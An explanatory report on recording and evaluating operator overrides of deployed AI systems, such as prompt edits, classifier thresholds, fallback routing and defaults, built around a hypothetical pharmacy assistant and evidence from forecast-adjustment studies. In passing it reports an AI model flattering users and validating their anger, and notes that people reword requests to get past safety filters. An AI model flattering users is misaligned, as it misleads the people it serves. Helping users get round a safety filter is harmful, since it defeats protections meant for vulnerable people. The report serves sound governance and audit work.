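# Logging and auditing manual overrides of AI system behavior in deployment

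## How operators change a released AI system, and what the records are for

A manual override is a deliberate change that an operator makes to an AI system's behavior after release, without retraining the main model. The operator is the organization that runs the system for users. It may have built the model, as OpenAI and Anthropic did, or it may rent one from a company like them and offer it through its own website. Besides the model, the system also includes written instructions, filters and settings, which the operator can change while people are using it.

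For each override, a careful operator records what changed, who changed it, when, why, and what effect that person predicted. These change records, kept in order, make up a change log. Staff add new entries but never rewrite old ones.

A hypothetical pharmacy chain has an assistant in its app, built on a rented language model, that receives 200,000 medication questions a week. A safety classifier, a separate and smaller model, scores each question for danger before it reaches the main model. If the score is above a set threshold, the customer gets a refusal. The chain installed this filter to catch people who are planning an overdose or a poisoning, but a parent who asks how much paracetamol is too much for a toddler uses much the same words. So the filter blocks many harmless questions (false positives). A harmful question that gets through is a false negative. Customers complain, pharmacists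 take calls that the assistant should have handled, and the chain wants to loosen the filter.

### The layers an operator can change

*Silent Updates* (2026), a study of how AI companies disclose changes to released systems, divides those changes into two kinds. Model-layer changes alter the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. System-layer changes, which include overrides, alter the prompts, classifiers, tool access or routing around the model but not its weights.

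The system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before anything the user writes, is the quickest part to change. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) points out that an operator can rewrite it instantly because it is ordinary text, and reproduces a week of edits to Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. On July 9, 2025, xAI deleted a line that encouraged well-substantiated but politically incorrect claims. On July 12 it added a similar line. On July 15 it told the model not to take its opinions from Musk or the company.

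Speed matters most when something has gone wrong. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company edited the system prompt late on a Sunday night to limit the damage. On Monday it began a full rollback to an earlier recorded configuration, which took around 24 hours.

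A system prompt reaches the users of the product it belongs to. Anthropic's consumer prompt opens every conversation in its web, desktop and mobile apps, but Anthropic's *System prompts* notes that updates to it do not apply to the API, through which other companies' software calls the model. An edit is easy to undo if somebody kept the old text. *AURA* (2026), a diagnostic tool for recommender systems, stores its prompts in a database, so its engineers can go back a version without redeploying any software. It is harder to undo only the part of an edit that did harm, because somebody has to find it first. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026) compared 12 dated releases of the official prompt for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models and counted an average of 1,319 words added or removed at each step.

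Operators can change filter thresholds almost as quickly. In Microsoft's cloud service, customers set the threshold at one of three levels, and by default the filter blocks content of medium or high severity. Microsoft's *Configure content filters* explains that customers can change or remove a filter at any time, though they need Microsoft's approval to switch filtering off. A customer can apply one configuration to several deployments, or name a different configuration in a single request, which overrides the usual one for that request only. A threshold change may therefore affect all of an operator's traffic or just one request. AWS's *Deploy your guardrail* describes how Amazon's cloud service saves filter versions as snapshots, so that an operator can undo a change by switching an application to another version.

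Moving a threshold doesn't make the classifier better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. If the pharmacy's filter gives worried parents and poisoners similar scores, a looser threshold lets more of both through. Fixing that requires retraining the classifier, which is slow. Retraining still counts as an override because the main model doesn't change. Anthropic launched its model Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because it judged that misuse could be catastrophic. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company then spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules, consulting experts, preparing new training data and retraining. In the company's testing, the new classifier cut biology-related blocks by about 85%, with much of the benefit going to everyday questions about symptoms and lab results. Anthropic did not release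 the change everywhere at once. Its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* gives August 6, 2026 as the date for its own apps and platform, with the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds "to follow".

Most of those blocked biology questions still got an answer through fallback, in which the operator sends a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. Fallback rules can change within days. In June 2026, after AI researchers complained about Fable 5's limits on AI development work, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it would make the limits visible that same week, with flagged requests going to its model Opus 4.8. Anthropic later sent such requests to Opus 5 instead, so comparing fallback answers from the two periods means comparing two different models.

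In Anthropic's apps, the fallback rule switches flagged requests to a weaker model automatically. API customers must set up the switch themselves, and until they do, a flagged request stops. A conversation that has fallen back stays on the weaker model until the user switches it, so conversations already moved would presumably remain there after Anthropic dropped the rule.

Operators can also route messages to a more careful model. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced that some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, would go to a reasoning model regardless of which model the user had picked. ChatGPT's head, Nick Turley, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that the switch applies message by message. Two consecutive answers in one chat can therefore come from different models.

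Operators can also change a system's behavior through its default settings, which users can change back but mostly don't. On March 4, 2026, Anthropic lowered the default "reasoning effort" in its programming tool Claude Code, which governs how long the model thinks before it answers. Users soon complained that the tool felt less intelligent. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company added startup notices and a more visible selector, but most users stayed on the new default. Anthropic reversed the change on April 7. Changing a default takes effect as fast as editing a prompt and is as easy to reverse, and it affects nearly everyone who never opens the settings menu.

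Tool permissions determine what the system may do besides write text, such as running code, editing files, browsing the web or acting without asking first. Operators set many of these in the system prompt itself. *Configuration, Not Conscience* scored prompts for such instructions and found the most markers, 922, in a 34,900-word prompt for Anthropic's work agent Cowork. Operators can change these permissions as quickly as any other text in the prompt, and the change applies to every user of that prompt. Withdrawing a permission does not restore files the agent deleted while the permission was in place.

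### What does not count as an override

Retraining the main model does not count as an override. The flattering version of GPT-4o came from retraining in which OpenAI added, among other changes, a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The Sunday-night prompt edit was an override. The two need different records because someone can write down exactly what an override changed, while a retrained model may differ from the old one in any respect.

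The supplier of a rented model may change it without telling anyone. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) calls the result behavioral drift and cites a 2023 measurement in which the share of GPT-4's code that ran exactly as generated fell from 52% to 10% between March and June, with no change of version. If the pharmacy's refusals jump in a week when its own staff changed nothing, the supplier may have caused the jump. This would not be an override by the pharmacy, but its log should still record the date when somebody noticed the jump. Otherwise, a later reader will attribute it to whichever of the pharmacy's own changes was closest in time.

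In hospitals, "override" often means a clinician dismissing a single computer alert, which is not how this report uses the word. The pharmacy's equivalent is a pharmacist who reads the assistant's answer to one customer and gives different advice. This helps that customer but doesn't change how the assistant answers the next one, so it isn't an override here, though many such corrections may be a good reason to make one.

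The term also excludes users' own settings, such as a Fable user switching off automatic fallback or a Claude Code user choosing a level of effort. In the hierarchy that Neumann and colleagues describe, instructions that users write for themselves rank lowest, below rules from the operator and the model's developer that users usually cannot see. Whether a change is an override depends on whose users one means. The pharmacy is Microsoft's customer when it adjusts a setting, but it is also the operator for the people asking about paracetamol, so for them the change is an override.

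### What a record is for

People use a change log to find out what was live at a given moment, learn who changed it and why, and test whether the change helped. Developers don't document most prompt edits, which makes all three harder.

When changes overlap, it is hard to reconstruct what was running on a given day, and a user's complaint is of little use to an investigator who doesn't know. While Claude Code's effort setting was low, Anthropic made another change, on March 26, meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions idle for over an hour. Because of a bug, the program kept clearing it every turn, and the model became forgetful. Anthropic fixed this on April 10. On April 16 it added a line to the system prompt to make the model less wordy, and on April 20 it removed the line. So a programmer using the model Opus 4.6 on April 5 may have had both low effort and the bug. On April 8 only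 the bug was left, on April 12 neither, and on April 17 there was the new prompt line. Anthropic wrote that the combined effect "looked like broad, inconsistent degradation", and at first its own tests did not reproduce the problems.

Outsiders have a harder time tracking changes to prompts. Anthropic publishes one version of the core prompt for its current models, used in some chats with web search turned off, and keeps the others private. Leaked prompts are a poor substitute. *Configuration, Not Conscience* found that successive leaked ChatGPT prompts differed by an average of 9,632 words, and treats this as a sign that the leaks are unstable, not as a measure of what OpenAI changed.

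Recording the reason for a change helps later readers see what kind of mistake it was, if it was one. Anthropic lowered the effort setting because long thinking made the program appear frozen. Its tests had predicted slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits for most tasks. The company later said it had made "the wrong tradeoff" because users preferred to wait, but it did not retract the prediction. With the reason on record, the next person to consider the same change knows to ask users what they want before rerunning the speed tests. The record should also include a name, and *AURA* describes a rule that a named person owns every change that ships. A new manager at the pharmacy who finds the threshold oddly high can then ask whether a colleague set it that way on purpose.

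Testing whether an override helped requires estimating what the system would have done over the same period without the change (the counterfactual). If the pharmacy loosens its filter in the first week of flu season, a before-and-after comparison could mislead, because people will be asking different questions and refusals might have risen or fallen anyway. The record gives the exact time of the change and the effect someone predicted before seeing the results, which makes it harder to count whatever happens as a success.

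### Why the wording of a prompt does not establish its effect

The line that Anthropic added on April 16 told the model to keep text between tool calls to 25 words or fewer and final answers to 100 unless the task needed more. It did not mention code quality, and the company had tested it for weeks without seeing any harm. Engineers ran ablations on a broader set of tests only after complaints, removing lines of the prompt to measure the effect of each. One of those tests showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. A reviewer could have learned the purpose of the edit by reading it carefully, but would not have learned about the drop.

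Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026) reviewed the research literature in *Prompt Governance?* to see whether cases like this are unlucky or usual. They searched for work from 2022 to 2025 on system prompts and similar standing instructions, narrowed 923 records to 287 papers, and extracted what each paper claimed such instructions can do. They sorted the claims under eight goals, from alignment and security to auditability, and marked each claim as supportive or critical. The counts split sharply on some questions that bear directly on overrides.

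| Claim about system prompts | Supportive | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| They can induce a specific behavior | 148 | 11 |
| Their effects are stable across contexts and time | 12 | 72 |
| Their effects transfer to other models or settings | 39 | 65 |
| The model responds alike to different phrasings | 1 | 52 |
| The resulting behavior matches what the author expected | 1 | 10 |

Most of these claims are compatible. A prompt edit very probably has some effect, but it is much less certain that the effect is the one its author intended, or that it will be the same next month, in a long conversation or on the supplier's next model. Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn (2024) could push a model's rate of misbehavior to nearly 0% or nearly 100% with strongly worded system prompts, while Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025) found models that sometimes followed lower-ranked instructions more reliably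 than higher-ranked ones.

Neumann and colleagues counted claims without weighing the experiments behind them, and one paper could contribute several, so 12 claims against 72 does not mean that an edit has a one-in-seven chance of a stable effect. The bottom row rests on only 11 claims. Many of the papers also studied older models, and the review did not trace how the claims changed over the years, so newer models may well follow instructions more steadily, although Anthropic's 3% came from models released in 2026.

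Neumann and colleagues warn of a "false sense of control" among policymakers, since US procurement rules and the EU's code of practice both treat the system prompt as something to inspect. An operator can make the same mistake with its own log. The text is also unreliable because several parties write instructions for the same model, in what the review calls a "prompt stack", and it may be that none of them sees all of it. A sentence that works in one stack can conflict with a hidden rule in another.

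The pharmacy could make this mistake by leaving the filter alone and adding a sentence to the system prompt that tells the assistant to answer parents' dosage questions fully and kindly. The parents whom the filter was blocking would still get refusals, because the classifier scores each question before the main model receives anything. In the log, however, the change would look like the right fix.

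## Deciding whether to override: evidence from adjusted forecasts

Before the pharmacy chain changes its filter or its prompt, it would help its staff to know how often human corrections improve a computer's output. There is very little evidence on this for AI assistants but a lot for demand forecasting, going back to the 1980s.

A demand forecast estimates how many units of a product customers will buy in a coming week or month. Software calculates a first figure from past sales. A planner then changes it, perhaps because they know about a promotion that the software has no data on. If the company stores both numbers, it can compare them with actual sales to see which was closer.

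### How to score an adjustment

The usual score is forecast value added, which is the error without the adjustment minus the error with it. A positive score means the planner helped. Suppose the software forecasts 100 units, the planner raises this to 120, and customers buy 105. The software was off by 5 and the planner by 15, so the value added is 5 − 15 = −10.

This planner was right that demand would be higher than 100, but raising the forecast to 120 still made it less accurate. An adjustment in the right direction helps only if it is less than twice the needed change. Sales came in 5 above the software's figure, so any forecast between 100 and 110 would have been an improvement. Wrongly cutting the forecast to 95 would have scored −5, doing half as much harm as raising it to 120.

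*Phorecaster365* (2026), a design for a system that forecasts pharmaceutical sales, computes the score only on cases matched by product, starting date and time horizon. It also keeps every version of each forecast, since a company that stores only the final one can't calculate the score. It warns against ranking planners by their scores, because managers may give the hardest products to certain planners, who will then look worse than they are.

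### What planners achieved at four companies

Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, collected more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four companies based in Britain: a drug company, a food company, a maker of cleaning products and a national retailer. At each company, software produced a first forecast. People from departments such as sales, marketing and production then met to discuss promotions, weather and stock, and agreed on a final figure. The drug company held 17 of these meetings a month, which took about 80 hours of staff time.

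On average, the adjustments made forecasts more accurate at the three manufacturers and less accurate at the retailer. *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (2006), a working paper by the same team that preceded the published study, splits the results by whether planners raised or lowered the software's figure. The published numbers may differ a little. Errors here are percentages of actual sales, and "wrong direction" means, for example, that planners raised a forecast when sales were below the software's original figure.

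| Adjustment | Number | Mean error, software | Mean error, adjusted | Median error, software | Median error, adjusted | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, raised | 4,013 | 29.1% | 39.6% | 20.2% | 17.6% | 34.4% |
| Manufacturers, lowered | 3,392 | 46.9% | 26.6% | 20.7% | 15.7% | 28.3% |
| Retailer, raised | 3,049 | 32.1% | 64.9% | 21.2% | 43.2% | 50.6% |
| Retailer, lowered | 2,409 | 40.9% | 28.5% | 25.0% | 20.9% | 20.5% |

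Lowering a forecast improved accuracy a great deal, while raising one mostly reduced it. At the manufacturers, however, raising forecasts reduced the median error even though it increased the mean, because a typical increase helped slightly but a few very bad ones outweighed the rest. An operator that looks only at how its overrides usually turn out could likewise miss a few that do more harm than the rest do good.

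Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, report that the manufacturers' net gain was 3.6 percentage points and would have been over 20 points if the companies had allowed only downward adjustments. The second figure is too high for this comparison because it covers only the lowered forecasts. Averaged over all the forecasts that planners adjusted, as the 3.6 points are, the gain from allowing only downward adjustments would be about 9 points, based on the working paper's figures.

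Fildes and Goodwin also write that planners adjusted 75% of forecasts. This can't be a share of the whole data set, because planners adjusted only 19% of its 66,068 forecasts. The working paper gives adjustment rates of 63%, 92% and 61% at the three manufacturers, but only 8% and 14% for the retailer's two product groups, which supplied most of the data.

Large adjustments did better than small ones. When the manufacturers' planners raised a forecast by more than the median amount, they got the direction right 74% of the time, compared with 55% for smaller increases. Fildes and Goodwin suggest that a big change takes courage, so planners make one only when they have good information, whereas they make many small changes just to show that they are doing their job.

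Banning small adjustments can make forecasts worse. When Fildes and colleagues cancelled the smaller half of the changes in held-out data, the manufacturers' mean error rose. They also tried halving every adjustment. This cut the manufacturers' mean error on raised forecasts from 42.5% to 38.1%, but increased the error on lowered forecasts from 29.8% to 49.3%, because those planners had been right to lower them and had, if anything, lowered them too little. A general rule such as "change less" can therefore do harm when it ignores why people are making the change.

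The retailer's results look terrible partly because the researchers scored the planners on how well they predicted sales, when the planners were trying to decide how much to stock. When the software forecast sales of 500, a planner might enter 550 because that much stock would cover all but the most extreme demand. The system recorded both numbers as "forecasts". An AI team can make the same mistake if one engineer loosens a filter to reduce complaints and another judges the change by how much harmful material got through.

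### Do other studies agree?

*Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and analyzed them all in the same way. Adjustments typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for only just over half of products. Raising a forecast was again more likely to make it worse, while lowering it usually helped, particularly when the cut was large.

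Random changes would improve a forecast less than half the time, since half of them would go the wrong way and some of the others would overshoot. The planners' changes helped just over half the time, so the planners were probably responding to something real, though perhaps only to visible faults in the software. The pooled analysis found only weak evidence that they made good use of information the software didn't have.

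Philip Hans Franses and Rianne Legerstee found less encouraging results at a drug company whose head office ran a statistical model and let local managers in 35 countries modify the forecasts. In *Does experts' adjustment to model-based forecasts contribute to forecast quality?* (2007), they reported that the forecasts were about equally good with or without the managers' changes. In *Do experts' adjustments on model-based SKU-level forecasts improve forecast quality?* (2010), they concluded that the managers' forecasts were at best as good as the model's and more often worse. The managers gave too much weight to their own contribution. In another 2010 paper, Franses and Legerstee found that shrinking the adjustments made the forecasts more accurate.

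The managers' changes were also easy to predict. In *Properties of expert adjustments on model-based SKU-level forecasts* (2009), the best predictor of a manager's next adjustment was that manager's previous one, which had about three times the weight of the model's past errors. The managers seem to have adjusted more out of habit than in response to news from the market. *Do statistical forecasting models for SKU-level data benefit from including past expert knowledge?* (Franses and Legerstee, 2013) tested whether the adjustments reflected a factor missing from the models and found that, on average, they did not.

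The findings above might be out of date if modern forecasting systems are different. Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl (2022), in *Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting*, studied 30 million forecasts that an AI system made for a large European retailer, one for each product, store and day. Planners changed about 5% of them, and only half of the changes were improvements, according to *Trust the machine! Enhancing the cooperation of humans and AI*, an account from KLU, the university behind the study. On average, the changes did not improve accuracy. Large increases were common and often wrong, while large cuts were rarer and more accurate.

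The studies disagree about whether large or small changes are better. Large changes did better at the British manufacturers, but *What drives the relevance and quality of experts' adjustment to model-based forecasts?* found that smaller ones were of higher quality in the drug company's 35 countries. Size is probably a proxy for people's reasons for making a change. Large changes will look good if people make them only when they have solid information, and bad if they make them out of enthusiasm. An operator shouldn't approve an edit, large or small, on the basis of its size.

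### When overriding the computer raised profits

A planner can make a forecast more accurate without raising profit, so a few researchers have measured profit directly. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, worked with a car parts retailer that had built a tool to flag slow-selling parts for removal from each store. The retailer's buyers rejected more than half of the tool's recommendations and kept the parts on the shelf.

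The company wanted to know whether the buyers overrode the tool out of pride or knowledge. George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) describes the researchers' 12-month experiment on more than 30,000 products. Some stores followed the buyers' decisions, while a random selection of other stores followed the tool's recommendations. Because those stores were chosen at random, the difference in profit was very likely due to the overrides.

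Stores that followed the buyers made 5.77% less profit. For products new to the market, however, the buyers' decisions raised profit by more than 23%. The tool relied on sales histories, which new products lack, but buyers could ask their contacts at the manufacturers. The manufacturers already knew how often a new part was failing because drivers get replacements through car dealers during the warranty period. Most of the retailer's parts were old, so the losses on old parts outweighed the gains on new ones.

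A later experiment at a spare parts chain had the opposite result. In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele let merchants change the forecast that went into a stocking algorithm, and profit was 4.92% higher on average than with no human intervention. The algorithm still decided how much each store should hold, whereas buyers in the earlier experiment had vetoed the tool's decision. People may do better when they supply a missing fact than when they overrule the answer, but the experiments probably differed in other ways too, so these two results can't establish that.

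The gains were very uneven. In their web appendix, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele sort 17,476 products into ten groups by the previous year's profit. The top two groups account for 97% of the net benefit, and in three of the lower groups the merchants' changes reduced profit. For the 521 new products, the merchants' changes cut the average squared error from 5.98 with the software alone to 2.35. For established products, their changes made practically no difference (2.26 against 2.25).

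The appendix also works out when a person with real information should keep quiet. Call the software's error ε and the merchant's change η. After the change, the spread of the errors is

var(ε + η) = var(ε) + var(η) + 2 cov(ε, η)

People are never perfectly consistent, so every round of changes adds some scatter, var(η). Changes that tend to go against the software's errors make the last term negative, but they reduce the overall variance only if the covariance is below −½ var(η). In the experiment, var(η) was 2,361 and the covariance was −2,065, so the merchants reduced the variance by about 1,768. With a covariance of −1,000, their changes would still have tended to go against the software's errors but would have made the forecasts worse.

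### Why adjustments go wrong

Fildes and Goodwin attribute most of the bad increases to optimism, because planners hear about promotions from the enthusiastic colleagues who designed them. The researchers also considered whether planners were right about the effect but expected it too early. If so, a planner who had just moved a forecast in the wrong direction should rarely do it again in the next period. At the manufacturers, 33% of the adjustments that followed a wrong-way one were also in the wrong direction, so late effects don't explain much.

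Overrides of AI systems, such as loosening a filter, have no exact equivalent of raising or lowering a forecast, so the operator can't copy the rule that downward adjustments are safer. The optimism to watch for is the belief that an edit will have its intended effect and no others, as with Anthropic's instruction asking Claude Code for shorter answers.

A large error in the previous forecast also prompts planners to intervene, according to Fildes and Goodwin (2024) in *Judgmental adjustments of computer-based forecasts*. The reaction seems to be stronger when the system is an AI. McKinley, Brau and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?*, using laboratory experiments and about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer. They found that managers made larger corrections after poor forecasts from AI than after equally poor ones from traditional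 software. They suggest that people expect more of AI and are more disappointed when it does badly. Encouragingly, managers made smaller adjustments as the system improved.

The practitioners interviewed for *Good intentions, unintended consequences* (2024) often thought that managers did more harm than good by overriding forecasts, because they responded to random variation and made new changes before the last one had had time to work. Suppose the pharmacy loosens the filter on Monday, and on Wednesday the manager reads complaints that customers sent the previous week. If nobody checks the dates, the manager may loosen the filter again.

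Other reasons for adjusting had little to do with demand. A consultant told Fildes and Goodwin that people at review meetings change more of the forecasts that come up early, and accept the later ones when they're tired. At the European retailer, planners corrected for weather and discounts that the AI system had already taken into account, so they counted those effects twice. But when planners there knew about something the system had no data on, such as a local event or a competitor's plans, the chance of improving the forecast rose above 70%.

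### A test for a proposed override

None of this tells an operator to leave its system alone. It suggests some questions to ask before changing it:

1. What do we know that the system isn't already taking into account? The parts buyers did well when they had news from manufacturers, and the grocery planners did badly when they corrected for a discount that was already in the forecast. For an AI system, "already" includes the rest of the prompt and any override that a colleague made last month.
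2. Would we want this change if last week's incident hadn't happened? If one bad answer is the whole case, somebody should count how many similar ones occur in an ordinary week.
3. Which conversations does our reason apply to? Overrides that were excellent for new car parts lost money on old ones, and the buyers made both.
4. Which number should move, by how much, and when will we look? Someone has to write this down beforehand, or the team may end up like the retailer's planners, who were aiming at one quantity while others measured another.

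Suppose a drug company tells the pharmacy that next month it will double the strength of its paracetamol syrup for children. The model was trained on the old strength, so its answers to parents may state twice the right dose. Adding the new strength to the system prompt is an easy override to justify, because the pharmacy has information that the model can't have, the change concerns one product, and staff can check the answers about that product on the day the strength changes.

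Suppose a father posts a screenshot of a refusal, it spreads, and by the afternoon a manager wants a looser filter. The screenshot shows one false positive in a week of 200,000 questions, and everyone already knew there were some. The proposal would be much stronger if pharmacists had read 500 blocked questions from an ordinary week and found that 450 were harmless. Even then, if nearly all 450 were about children's doses, the finding would support a change for those questions but provide little evidence about the questions on sleeping pills that the same threshold also blocks.

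An operator may sometimes have to act on weak evidence. If the assistant might be encouraging people to hurt themselves, it would be wrong to wait for 500 examples, because a few days of needless refusals would do much less harm. Fildes and Goodwin recommend that forecasters first estimate the most likely demand, then adjust separately for the cost of having too much or too little stock. Similarly, the pharmacy should record how likely it thinks the harm is separately from how bad it would be. If it combines the two into one number, nobody can later tell whether the staff misjudged the danger or judged it correctly and chose to be careful.

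### Where the comparison with forecasting breaks down

The database keeps the software's original forecast of 100 after the planner changes it to 120. When the pharmacy loosens its filter, however, a parent who would have been refused gets an answer, so the refusal never happens. Staff could run the stored question through the old filter to see whether the filter would have blocked it, but they still wouldn't know whether the parent would have rephrased the question, telephoned a pharmacist or given up.

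An override of an AI system also can't be checked against a later sales figure, as an adjusted forecast can. Most people who get a refusal don't write in to explain why they were asking, and someone who got help with a poisoning certainly won't. Complaints are a poor substitute for sales figures. Anthropic started looking into reports about Claude Code in early March 2026, and wrote that at first they were "challenging to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback". Its own staff were little help because they were using different builds of the program from the public (InfoQ, 2026).

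A planner's adjustment affects one product for one period, and researchers can average thousands of these adjustments. An operator might make 30 edits in a year, each of which affects every conversation. Heavy traffic can help the operator measure what a particular edit did, if there is something to compare it with. But a million conversations under one prompt show the effect of only one edit, so they can't show whether the team's edits are usually any good. A pharmacist's correction for one customer is more like a planner's adjustment, but it isn't an override.

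Unlike a planner's forecast adjustment, a safety override needs to be scored more than once, because people can adapt to it. People who want dangerous information reword their requests when a filter stops them, and they can share what works, whereas customers for brake pads don't change their driving to defeat a forecast. An override may therefore score well in its first week and badly in its tenth, even if the operator changes nothing else.

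The forecasting results also depend on how good the software was. At the British retailer, Fildes and colleagues found that repeating the last period's sales gave a smaller average error than either the software or the planners. Leaving such a bad starting point alone isn't a cautious choice. An AI operator's first settings may be bad too, as Anthropic's biology filter for Fable 5 was for people asking about their symptoms. So it would be a mistake to assume that "about half" of AI overrides succeed. The finding that seems safest to apply to AI is that successful adjustments were nearly always based on a specific piece of information that the computer lacked.

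### Has anyone scored AI overrides this way?

There appears to be no published study that compares each override of a live AI system with what would have happened without it and reports how many helped. A company could have done this privately. Public accounts cover single cases, such as Anthropic's account of the prompt line it withdrew after four days, and companies have more reason to write about a change when users have noticed that it went wrong.

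The closest research uses benchmarks, where the old and new versions can answer the same questions. In *Reflective Prompt Tuning through Language Model Function-Calling* (2026), a language model repeatedly revises a prompt, and the researchers record how the score changes after each type of revision. On a task involving formulas, instructions about units, scale and format improved the score most clearly, and instructions about rounding helped less. This measurement is quite close to forecast value added, but the researchers made it on the training questions, so it probably overstates the gains somewhat. Benchmark questions also have correct answers, which most of the pharmacy's conversations lack.

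*PatchBench* (2026) comes closer to the pharmacy's problem because it checks whether a change harms other behavior. It tests methods that alter a model's internal signals as it runs to make it refuse harmful requests, and it scores the model with and without the alteration on both harmful and harmless prompts. With one small model, a method called AST raised the score on harmful prompts from 40.1 to 95.6 but cut the score on harmless ones from 98.6 to 66.8. Another method, AlphaSteer, scored 92.5 on harmful prompts and 94.2 on harmless ones. A team that measured only refusals of harmful requests would have picked AST. However, a language model wrote the test prompts, so they don't show what a determined person would type after the first refusal.

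## Writing and storing the change record

After the pharmacy chain decides to loosen its filter, someone should write the change record before anyone adjusts the setting, because people soon forget which alternatives they rejected.

Suppose the chain's pharmacists have read their 500 blocked questions, and 430 of the 450 harmless ones came from parents asking about children's doses. The app has a page on children's medicines, and the chain can set a separate threshold for questions sent from it. The classifier's scores run from 0 to 1, and a higher threshold lets more questions through. The table compares a record the chain could write with a useless one.

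| Field | What a later reader needs to know | Usable record | Useless record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before and after | What exactly changed? | Refusal threshold on the children's medicines page, from 0.60 to 0.75; other pages stay at 0.60 | "tweak filter" |
| Model version | Which model was answering? | Supplier's dated version of August 14, 2026; safety classifier version 3 | |
| Other live settings | What else could explain the results? | System prompt version 41, with the new syrup strength (record 117); no fallback | |
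| Affected users | Who will notice? | Everyone asking from that page, about 24,000 questions a week | |
| Author | Whom can I ask? | P. Lindqvist, app team | "admin" |
| Approver | Who agreed to it? | J. Barrow, chief pharmacist | |
| Time | When did it take effect? | November 3, 2026, 10:00 UTC | November 3 |
| Triggering evidence | Why now? | 500 blocked questions from the week of October 5: 450 harmless, 430 about children's doses | |
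| Alternatives rejected | What else did they consider? | A new line in the prompt (the filter blocks these questions before they reach the model); 0.75 on every page (too few sleeping-pill questions in the sample); retraining the classifier (better, but not ready until January) | |
| Predicted effect | What would count as success? | Refusals on the page fall from 1,800 to about 600 in the week of November 9; Lindqvist checks on November 17 | |
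| Harm to watch for | What might go wrong? | People planning an overdose learn to ask from this page; pharmacists read 300 answers a week to questions scoring between 0.60 and 0.75 | |
| Rollback condition | When do we undo it? | Back to 0.60 the same day if they find two answers that would help someone plan an overdose | |
| Expiry date | When does it end if nobody acts? | January 29, 2027, unless Barrow renews it | |

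A record that somebody tweaked the filter on November 3 is accurate but useless, because a manager who reads it in December, after a rise in worrying questions, can't tell which way the threshold moved or on which pages. Choosing 0.75 also requires calculating how many harmless and harmful questions score in that range, and the record should link to that calculation. In an emergency, the author can note what changed, when and why, and add the other fields in a second entry the next day.

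### Getting the technical fields right

The before-and-after field should hold the whole prompt as well as the changed line. *Prompting in the Wild* (Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) describes a prompt with an instruction to write code in chunks of 400 lines. A developer changed this to 150 but left a request for the next 400 lines in the prompt's last line. A colleague who saw only the edited line would have missed the inconsistency.

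The change record should include the supplier's dated identifier for the model version. Many suppliers also offer a moving name, such as "gpt-4o", which they point at newer versions over time. *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells* (2025) warns that the weights, prompts and safety filters under a moving name can change without notice, and recommends calling a fixed version and recording it. Release notes are not enough to track these changes, because suppliers rarely disclose what a new version has made worse, according to *Test Before You Deploy*.

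The other live settings are the easiest to get wrong, because much of what a model receives is outside the system prompt. For *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Paixão, Tavares and colleagues (2026) ran 1,886 releases of five coding agents, programs in which a model reads files and runs commands, and intercepted the first request each release sent to its main model. In the latest release of Claude Code, the system prompt made up only 13% of the request. Descriptions of the model's tools made up 77%, and they also contained rules about behavior. In one release, Anthropic replaced 18 of these descriptions with a single search tool, then restored them the next day. Someone who saved only the system prompts would have no record that the 18 descriptions had been removed.

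Text can also change without anyone editing it. Paixão and colleagues explain that a developer may alter one line of code so that the program sends a different prompt file, or a default setting may control whether the program sends a passage. It is therefore safest to save a complete request, exactly as the model received it, from before and after the override. The pharmacy could send a harmless test question both times and keep the two requests.

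### How well people document changes now

Developers rarely describe prompt changes in detail when they save them. Tafreshipour and colleagues collected 1,262 prompt changes made up to August 1, 2024, in 243 open-source Python projects. Programmers save their work in batches called commits, each with a short message. Of 931 commits that changed a prompt, 204 (21.9%) had a message that mentioned the change, and 142 of those messages (69.6%) were generic, such as "Tweak prompts". Only 62 of the 931 commits, about 7%, had messages that gave any specifics.

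The researchers also tried to rerun changes to see whether they had worked. Of 101 projects with documented prompt changes, only seven had test cases or example inputs that made this possible. In four of them the model's answers changed as the developer had intended, in two they stayed the same, and in one the model added material that nobody had asked for. Seven cases are too few to establish a success rate, so I would put more weight on the other 94 projects, where an outsider had no way to check. This is a reason for the pharmacy to keep the 500 questions with the record, so that somebody can run them again.

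Newer figures look better. Paixão and colleagues traced changes in the instructions of four open-source coding agents, in releases up to August 2026, to 496 pull requests (proposed changes that colleagues can review before they go in) and stand-alone commits. Developers gave some reason in 90% of cases, but explained the change to the instructions in only 48%. The other reasons covered only the accompanying code, such as a new feature. Some of the improvement since 2024 is because Paixão's team also read pull requests, review comments and linked discussions, while Tafreshipour's team read only commit messages. The four agents are also major products from companies such as OpenAI and Google, and smaller teams may do worse.

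Developers gave no reason for 7% of pull requests and 38% of commits that bypassed them. Reviewers may have asked for explanations, or developers may have skipped the pull request when a change seemed too small to explain. Only 13 of the 496 cited safety, and even among 24 explained changes to the rules on permissions and hard-to-reverse actions, just two did. An auditor who searched the stated reasons for the word "safety" would therefore miss most of the changes that affect it, so the pharmacy's record has a separate field for possible harm.

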